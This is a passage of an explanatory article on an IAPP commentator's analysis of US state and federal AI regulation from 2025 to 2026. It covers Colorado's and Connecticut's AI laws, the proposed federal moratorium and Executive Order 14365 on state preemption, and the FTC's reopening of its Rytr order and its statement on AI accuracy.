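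He called 1 January 2027 "the real start of the compliance era". Penalties in Colorado may take longer to arrive. The court's order bars the attorney general from enforcing the old act or its replacement over any violation that occurs up to 14 days after a ruling on xAI's request for an injunction. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reported that the suspension was still in force in early October. xAI's deadline is also open to interpretation. The order gives the company 28 days from the final adoption of rules implementing the 2024 act or "any legislation that may replace or amend" it. Davis Wright Tremaine counted the 28 days from the new statute itself, which put the deadline at 11 June 2026. The wording can also refer to the rules that implement the new statute, which were still in draft in late October.

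The Colorado Attorney General's Office filed its first draft of the rules in August. A revised draft in October kept the January start date, and the attorney general promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations". In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that this promise was not binding, and asked for at least twelve months after final publication. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and two other advocacy groups urged the state to strengthen the rules.

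### A right to know

The column about the failed special session, from the autumn of 2025, asked what lawmakers mean by AI transparency. Zweifel-Keegan noticed that the last Colorado compromise had kept notices to consumers, and a way for them to correct their data, even as negotiators cut other duties. He called transparency the "unspoiled core" of AI governance laws and divided it into four layers:

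- **Notice of automation:** people learn that they are dealing with an AI system, such as a chatbot.
- **Disclosure of consequences:** they learn that the system may affect their rights or opportunities.
- **Data provenance:** they can find out what personal data trained the system or went into it, and sometimes correct or delete it.
- **Explainability:** they learn which factors influenced the result, and how much weight their data had.

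How useful each layer is depends on the person. A rejected borrower gains little from being told that the bank uses AI, but may spot an error if told that a missed payment counted against the application. Zweifel-Keegan conceded that transparency can seem a minimal protection, and that the law against deceptive business practices arguably requires it already. He thought that whether people also get real choice and redress would depend on how legislators and companies interpret the four layers. He recommended approaching this with "consumer autonomy in mind", one of the few preferences he states in these columns.

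He had just moderated a conference discussion between Maroney, the Connecticut senator, and Michelle Lopes Maldonado, a Virginia legislator. Maroney doubted that a broad bill on consequential decisions could pass in 2026 and planned to focus on "general transparency, just a right to know". He wrote in the column that both legislators had passed broad AI bills that their governors vetoed. This is true of Virginia, but no such bill reached Governor Ned Lamont in Connecticut.

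Maroney's SB 2 passed the Connecticut Senate in 2024, but Lamont threatened a veto. Lamont objected to regulating AI state by state, as Lazzaro (2024) reports in *Connecticut swings big on AI regulation—and strikes out*, and the bill stalled in the House. Colorado had modelled its act on that bill, and Maroney's 2025 version stayed close to Colorado's, according to MultiState's *The Return of Connecticut's SB 2*. The new version also put duties on developers of general-purpose AI models. The Senate passed a stripped-down text, but the House again failed to pass it because of a veto threat, as Connecticut Senate Democrats acknowledged that June. Zweifel-Keegan and Sentinella reported the outcome correctly in their review of the session.

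The third attempt succeeded. SB 5 passed the Senate 32–4 and the House 131–17, and Freshfields' *Connecticut Poised to Enact One of the Nation's Most Comprehensive AI Laws* (2026) credits provisions that Lamont wanted, including a programme for testing AI products under lighter regulation. He signed it on 29 May 2026. The law covers subjects from chatbots to whistleblowers, but its rules on automated decisions apply only to employment. *Connecticut Enacts Comprehensive AI Legislation* (Marmor, Serafino and Sisto, 2026) explains that employers must give notice, state the main reasons for an adverse decision, and let the person correct the data. They need not assess risks or offer an appeal. The statute does not use the term "algorithmic discrimination", but it adds automated tools to the state's existing ban on employment discrimination.

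These duties apply to systems deployed from October 2027. One requires employers to tell applicants about their right to opt out of profiling under Connecticut's privacy law, even though that right does not apply to employment. Still, SB 5 gives people reasons and corrections as well as a notice, whereas Maroney had thought only a right to know was achievable.

### Narrower bills on more subjects

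By then Zweifel-Keegan was writing less about general AI acts, because legislators were proposing fewer of them. In early 2026 he and David Botero, a research fellow at the IAPP, published *Five AI trends in the 2026 US state legislative session*, which cites a count of 86 bills on private-sector AI in 2023 and 589 in 2025. One of the five trends was that legislators now preferred bills on particular harms or kinds of system. The other four were rules for the most powerful "frontier" models, chatbot safety, a right to appeal automated decisions, and limits on prices that sellers set using a customer's personal data.

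Chatbots drew the most attention, with more than 60 bills in 30 states. They also counted twelve bills on appeals in at least eight states, and most of those bills would have let a human reviewer overturn the system's decision. No bill with that wording had passed yet, but they thought states would very likely keep proposing it. Colorado enacted a form of human review that May, while Connecticut left it out.

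The trend towards narrow bills makes the IAPP's tracker of state AI legislation less complete. It lists only bills that apply to private companies across sectors, so it omits many bills on health care, employment and pricing. Sentinella and Zweifel-Keegan also warned that it marks a voluntary safe harbour the same way as a mandatory duty. A compliance officer who used it as a checklist could think a state requires a risk programme when the state only offers legal protection to companies that have one.

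The same change of emphasis shows in *Federal and State Privacy and AI Legislation in 2026*, a set of slides he presented with Tatiana Rice of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank. The two summed up the AI landscape as "Federal Talk, State Action". Under the heading "Chatbots, Chatbots, Chatbots", they listed the year's five new AI laws, in Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon and Washington. They gave Colorado's rewrite one slide, on scope, requirements, consumer rights and liability. They also saw chatbot bills starting to include wider AI rules, on matters such as training data and advertising.

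He and Botero found that states agreed most quickly on frontier models. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, a year after its governor vetoed a more ambitious bill, SB 1047. SB 53 requires the largest developers to document how they govern their models and to report catastrophic risks, such as an incident that could kill more than 50 people or cause over a billion dollars in damage. New York's RAISE Act began with different definitions, duties and penalties, but an amendment in March 2026 brought it close to California's law. In *The new frontier*, he and Botero call this the "Sacramento Effect". Some differences remain, including California's whistleblower protections and New York's shorter deadline for reporting incidents. Few companies build such models, which probably makes agreement easier than it is for hiring software that thousands of employers use.

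California has also moved towards the outside checks that Zweifel-Keegan recommended in 2023. SB 813, enacted in 2026, directs a state agency to set requirements for independent organisations that assess the risks of AI systems, according to the law firm Wiley's *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments* (2026).

In a column for the IAPP on 4 December 2026, he argued that all these frontier laws, including a similar one in Illinois, assume that a model is a finished object that someone can examine at set points in its development. He wrote that the newest proposals try to regulate the speed of development instead. A developer can meet SB 53's requirements for each model it releases and still release new ones faster than anyone outside the company can assess them.

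## What does he say about federal efforts to block state AI laws and change FTC enforcement?

In May 2025, Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee proposed a ten-year moratorium that would have barred states and cities from enforcing any law "regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. Zweifel-Keegan analysed the text in *US House committee seeks moratorium on state AI rules* before the committee met to vote on it. He focused on what the ban would cover and did not say whether Congress should pass it.

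### What the moratorium would have suspended

The moratorium came with a "rule of construction", a clause that tells courts how to read the rest of a provision. Zweifel-Keegan worked through its nested exceptions and concluded that the moratorium would suspend most state requirements on the design, performance, data handling, documentation or liability of AI systems. A requirement would survive if federal law imposed it, or if it came from a general law that treated AI the same as other systems "that provide comparable functions". States could also keep laws that made AI easier to deploy.

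A ban on discrimination in lending would therefore have stayed in force because it applies whether or not a bank uses AI to make its decisions, but a law requiring bias assessments only for AI lending tools would not have.

Most of the 19 comprehensive privacy laws had provisions that applied only to automated decisions. The moratorium covered "automated decision systems", which it defined to include software that "materially influences" a human decision as well as software that replaces one. Zweifel-Keegan concluded that states would lose the power to enforce their rules on automated decisions but could still enforce the rest of their privacy laws, provided courts treated the two parts as separable.

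| Kind of state law | Effect of the moratorium, in his reading |
|---|---|
| Acts on high-risk AI, such as Colorado's | Suspended |
| AI rules for employers | Suspended |
| Rules for developers of foundation models | Suspended |
| ADMT provisions in privacy laws | Suspended |
| The rest of those privacy laws | In force, if separable |
| Civil-rights and consumer laws that treat all technology alike | In force |
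| Biometric privacy laws, such as Illinois's | Unclear |
| Rules for a state's own use of AI | Unclear |

People who had written privacy laws disagreed about the fourth row. Steve Elkins, who wrote Minnesota's, told the IAPP that its profiling provisions would probably be blocked even though they never mention AI. Collin Walke, a former Oklahoma legislator, doubted that the proposal would affect existing privacy laws at all. Zweifel-Keegan's reading is the more natural one because the text names automated decision systems. But a state could have argued that it treated AI and comparable systems alike, since many profiling rules cover any automated processing, including a simple points formula that involves no statistics or machine learning.

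Under the suspension, job applicants ranked by an employer's software could still have sued for discrimination. But the state could not have made the employer tell them about the ranking, and people who don't know about a ranking are unlikely to sue over it.

### Why it was in a budget bill

The committee put the moratorium in a budget reconciliation bill, which the Senate can pass by simple majority because the filibuster does not apply. But the Byrd rule lets senators strike provisions that have no budgetary effect, or whose budgetary effect is "merely incidental" to some other purpose. Keeping a provision that breaks the rule takes 60 votes.

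Zweifel-Keegan noticed that the moratorium appeared alongside USD 500 million for the Commerce Department to modernise federal computer systems with commercial AI. He inferred that the committee was preparing to argue to the Senate that differing state laws would slow the spread of commercial AI and so make it harder for the government to buy. He added that critics would find this argument contrived. He was right about the committee's reasoning. Bracy reports in *Proposed federal moratorium on US state-level AI regulation passes House committee* that the committee's chair, Brett Guthrie, defended the ban as a set of "guardrails" for the federal project. The committee approved the ban 29–24, and the full House passed the bill on 22 May.

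Supporters of the AI ban also had a precedent in the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, which stopped states from imposing new taxes on internet access and online sales for three years. They credited such policies with the growth of the internet economy. Zweifel-Keegan thought the comparison was imperfect because taxes on online sales are closely tied to interstate commerce, which Congress has power to regulate, while the link between state AI rules and interstate commerce is "almost certainly more attenuated". That difference seems modest, since companies sell AI products nationwide. The length of the ban is a better reason for caution, because Congress made the three-year tax moratorium permanent in 2016 and the AI ban was to start at ten years.

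### Is a moratorium different from preemption?

Zweifel-Keegan distinguished a moratorium from preemption, which he wrote requires the federal government to "commit to positive policies" in the area it takes over. A moratorium puts nothing in place of the state laws, so he saw it as a fallback that might be easier to defend "under principles of federalism".

Frazier and Thierer (2025), in *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*, a guide from the free-market R Street Institute, instead classify the moratorium as "express preemption", a term they apply to any federal statute that forbids states to enforce certain laws, whether or not Congress supplies rules of its own. They cite the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, which stopped states from regulating fares while Congress was dismantling federal controls. LawAI, a legal think tank that favours narrower preemption, likewise describes the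 moratorium as a proposal to preempt state AI laws and replace them with "essentially nothing".

The Supreme Court's decision in *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018) supports R Street on this point. The Court struck down a federal law that barred states from authorising sports betting, because Congress may not give orders to state legislatures. A provision validly preempts state law only if it rests on one of Congress's constitutional powers and is best read as regulating private actors, even if its wording doesn't mention them. The Court gave the example of the airline act, which is worded as a command to states but in effect gives airlines a right to set fares free of state control.

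The AI moratorium could be defended in the same way, as giving companies a right to build and use AI free of AI-specific state rules. Its defenders would have needed that argument, because under *Murphy* a ban that is not preemption is an unconstitutional order to the states. So the distinction Zweifel-Keegan tentatively offered probably gets the law backwards. Under *Murphy*, a federal ban on enforcing a state's rules for its own agencies (the last row of the table) would have been especially hard to defend, because those rules do not regulate private companies.

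### The "learning period" and its opponents

Supporters called the moratorium a "learning period". Frazier and Thierer pointed to the large number of state AI bills and argued that complying with many different reporting and audit rules would hurt small companies most. They also argued that the country could wait safely because general laws on consumer protection, civil rights and defective products would still apply. Ben Rossen, a lawyer at OpenAI, told an IAPP event that the patchwork of state privacy laws had become "manageable" as states borrowed from each other, but he doubted AI laws would converge as well. Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, also supported a pause to give Congress time to write a national law.

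The states objected mainly that Congress had no such law ready. Tom Kemp, the head of California's privacy agency, said there was "nothing to fall back on". Giovanni Capriglione, the Republican who wrote Texas's AI law, doubted that Congress could pass anything adequate soon. The National Conference of State Legislatures argued that the ban broke the Byrd rule. A group of legislators from seven states and a New York University professor suggested that the ban conflicted with the Tenth Amendment, which reserves to the states the powers the Constitution does not give the federal government.

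The moratorium's supporters were right that many laws would have survived it. In *The state enforcement playbook is already spreading beyond social media*, Zweifel-Keegan describes how eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026 over its safety claims for ChatGPT, using ordinary statutes against unfair and deceptive practices. The moratorium would probably have allowed those lawsuits. But general laws rarely require a company to explain an automated refusal or offer a human appeal. It is also unclear what anyone would have learned about such rules during ten years when no state could enforce them, and the proposal did not require Congress to act when the ten years ended.

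### From the Senate to the executive order

The Senate's version dropped the outright ban and made the pause a condition of federal broadband money. This avoided most of the difficulty under *Murphy*, because Congress can, within limits, attach conditions to grants that states are free to refuse. How much a state would lose by refusing depended on whether the condition applied to the whole USD 42 billion broadband fund or only to a new USD 500 million. The Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the Byrd rule, asked the sponsors which it was.

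Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, negotiated a shorter and narrower version of the moratorium with its main sponsor, Senator Ted Cruz, but withdrew her support a day later. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium. Supporters tried again that autumn with the annual defence bill, but failed.

President Trump then turned to the executive branch. Executive Order 14365, which he signed on 11 December 2025, did four main things:

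- It told the Justice Department to set up an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws in court.
- It told the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state laws within 90 days.
- It told the FTC and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the telecoms regulator, to look for ways to override state rules.
- It threatened some broadband funding for states with "onerous" AI laws.

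The order also includes a promise not to seek preemption of state laws on children's online safety or on a state's own use of AI. The promise is in the part about future legislation, so it does not limit the task force.

An executive order cannot repeal a state statute. Elliot Tarloff, a former FCC privacy official, told the IAPP that he could not think of "any statutory hook" for the FCC to preempt state AI laws. Tyler Bridegan, who used to enforce Texas's privacy laws, warned that courts often block only part of a law. A company may then have to decide whether to obey the disputed part while the case continues.

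### Trading children's safety for preemption

By June 2026 the White House was trying to attach preemption to something Congress wanted. In *The plan to trade kids' safety rules for AI preemption*, Zweifel-Keegan describes meetings between the administration, advocacy groups and technology companies about a joint package. Blackburn was now negotiating for the package, which her office said would include the Kids Online Safety Act, protection against unauthorised digital copies of people, and age verification, but no "blanket preemption".

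He thought compromise would be hard, and most of the obstacles he named had little to do with AI. The Senate's version of the Kids Online Safety Act put a duty of care on platforms, while the House version relied on parental controls. Democrats and Republicans on the House committee also disagreed about preemption and about the privacy costs of checking users' ages. Relations between Blackburn and Cruz had not recovered from the year before. John Thune, the Senate majority leader, had warned that many senators worried about states' rights. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, saw little time in the calendar, and Zweifel-Keegan guessed that he would rather wait until after the November elections, when his party expected to be stronger.

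He was right about the timing. News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) reported in late September that the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the elections was a weak one on electricity costs. Democrats then won the House.

The column also mentioned a "tepid" response to a rival plan, the Great American AI Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had released in draft on 4 June. The draft would have preempted state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), but it was much narrower than the 2025 moratorium. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* explains that it applied to state rules on developing AI, but not to general laws or rules that apply after a company deploys a system. California's frontier-model law was at risk, but state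 chatbot laws were not. Even so, 104 Democratic state legislators, 98 Republicans and one independent asked Congress to remove the preemption, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026).

### Congress and the task force in December 2026

As of early December 2026, Congress has not preempted state AI laws. Obernolte and Trahan have turned part of their draft into the FRONTIER Act, which would require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, undergo independent audits and report serious incidents. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes the act's preemption clause, which would bar new state obligations on developers in those three areas. States could still regulate companies that deploy AI, so the ADMT rules that the 2025 moratorium would have suspended look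 fairly safe. A broad reading of "developer" could change that for a company that builds its own hiring software.

In November, Trahan proposed to weaken the clause further through "floor preemption", under which a state law would stay in force if it protected people more than the federal one. Which laws qualify could depend on whether a court compares them with the federal standard provision by provision or as a whole, because a law can be stricter in some areas and weaker in others. New York's frontier law, for example, is stricter than California's on reporting deadlines but weaker on whistleblowers.

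The two sides still disagree over preemption, though less than in 2025. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that at a panel on 1 December, Matt Schruers of the Computer & Communications Industry Association said the industry wanted a "harmonized national approach", not preemption for its own sake. Alan Butler of EPIC wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative from Utah, wanted the federal government to handle catastrophic risks and the states to handle children's safety, deepfakes and fraud. He objected to the FRONTIER Act's three-year preemption because "three years is a lifetime in AI".

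The Justice Department has gone to court over state AI laws but has not won a ruling against one. It joined xAI's lawsuit over Colorado's 2024 act, which the legislature replaced before any judge decided the case. In August it filed a statement supporting xAI's challenge to Minnesota's ban on AI tools that make fake nude images, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026). The litigation group is separate from the task force on criminal and civil AI cases that Dille reported on in November in *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (2026).

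### Reopening the FTC's old orders

Federal AI policy also changed at the FTC, whose consent orders serve many of the purposes of a national privacy law. In July 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan called for a review of all the agency's final orders and for changes to any that "unduly burden AI innovation". In an IAPP column that week, Zweifel-Keegan wrote that this could have "profound implications" for privacy and AI governance.

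Zweifel-Keegan was first struck that the White House had given the instruction at all. The FTC is an independent agency, and presidents had traditionally influenced it by choosing its chair. In his 2023 AI order, President Biden promised in general terms that the government would enforce consumer law, but avoided telling the commission what to do. Zweifel-Keegan wrote that openly directing it was "until now, taboo". He also noted that the item did not specify who would carry out the review, though he expected the FTC to do it.

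He then explained how easily the FTC can undo an order. The FTC Act lets the commission change an order if the facts or the law have changed, or if "the public interest so requires". The commission sets out the proposed change in an order to show cause, and the company has 30 days to respond. If it does not object, the sitting commissioners can approve the change themselves. A company will seldom object to lighter terms, so nobody may argue for keeping the old ones.

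Zweifel-Keegan singled out the order against Rytr, a small company that sells an AI writing assistant, as "ripe for re-examination". In 2024 the FTC alleged that Rytr's tool could produce large numbers of fake customer reviews, and the settlement banned the company from offering a review generator. Most of the FTC's AI cases at the time were against companies that exaggerated what their products could do, and commissioners of both parties supported those cases. Both Republican commissioners dissented in Rytr, arguing that the agency was punishing a developer for what its customers might do. One of them, Andrew Ferguson, had since become chairman.

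The FTC set aside the entire Rytr order on 22 December 2025. In its *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, the commission said the original complaint had not shown any violation of the law. The complaint did not allege that anyone had published a false review written with the tool, or that Rytr knew of one. The commission concluded that the settlement therefore protected nobody and burdened innovation. Rytr had consented in advance and waived its procedural rights, so the commission skipped even the 30-day step. The commission quoted Ferguson's dissent at length and said the AI Action Plan "requires" the review, which suggests the old taboo had weakened considerably. According to Broadband Breakfast's *FTC Vacates Consent Order Against AI Company Rytr* (2025), the commission then had only two members, both Republicans.

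In 2023, the FTC barred Rite Aid from using facial recognition for five years, alleging that the pharmacy chain's system had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. Zweifel-Keegan called this the most notable AI order under then-chair Lina Khan. He valued its detailed instructions on the tests and safeguards a company should use to limit bias and privacy harms in biometric AI. They gave privacy officers something close to a checklist when the country had no federal AI statute.

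The FTC's reasons for dropping the Rytr order do not undermine its order against Rite Aid, because Rytr was a developer whose customers might have deceived someone, while Rite Aid was a deployer whose own use of a system had allegedly hurt people in its shops. Those reasons also leave open the larger question in Zweifel-Keegan's column of whether big technology companies, all under FTC orders, would argue that their orders hold back innovation too.

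### The FTC's statement on AI accuracy

The December 2025 executive order had also told the FTC to explain when its ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws that require changes to the "truthful outputs" of AI models. The agency had 90 days to do this, according to *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* (Moriarty, 2026), but didn't publish a proposed policy statement until 1 July 2026. Both of its commissioners voted to seek public comment.

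The FTC argues that a company may be deceiving people if they believe its AI system is trying to give accurate answers but the company has secretly adjusted it to serve an ideological aim. In the agency's view, a state law does not excuse this. Using Colorado's AI Act as an example, the FTC (2026) said that federal law "impliedly" preempts such a statute wherever the two conflict, meaning that the state law gives way even though Congress never said so.

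A developer might find that its hiring tool rejects too many older applicants and adjust the scores to comply with a state discrimination law. On the FTC's theory, the developer might have deceived an employer it didn't tell about the adjustment. In a comment filed by the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office (2026), attorneys general from 20 states and the District of Columbia replied that customers expect products to comply with the law, and that correcting a biased tool can make it more accurate. They also argued that only Congress or the courts can decide that federal law preempts state law.

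The FTC's theory has another weakness. The law firm BCLP (2026) points out that the statement emphasises disclosure over prohibition. If a developer can avoid deception by disclosing the adjustment, it can obey both the state and the FTC, and most of the conflict disappears. Colorado is also a poor example now that its legislature has removed the duty of care from the act. The statement was still a proposal in late November 2026. Even a final version would not bind a court, though it might make a cautious developer hesitate to adjust a biased tool without telling its customers.
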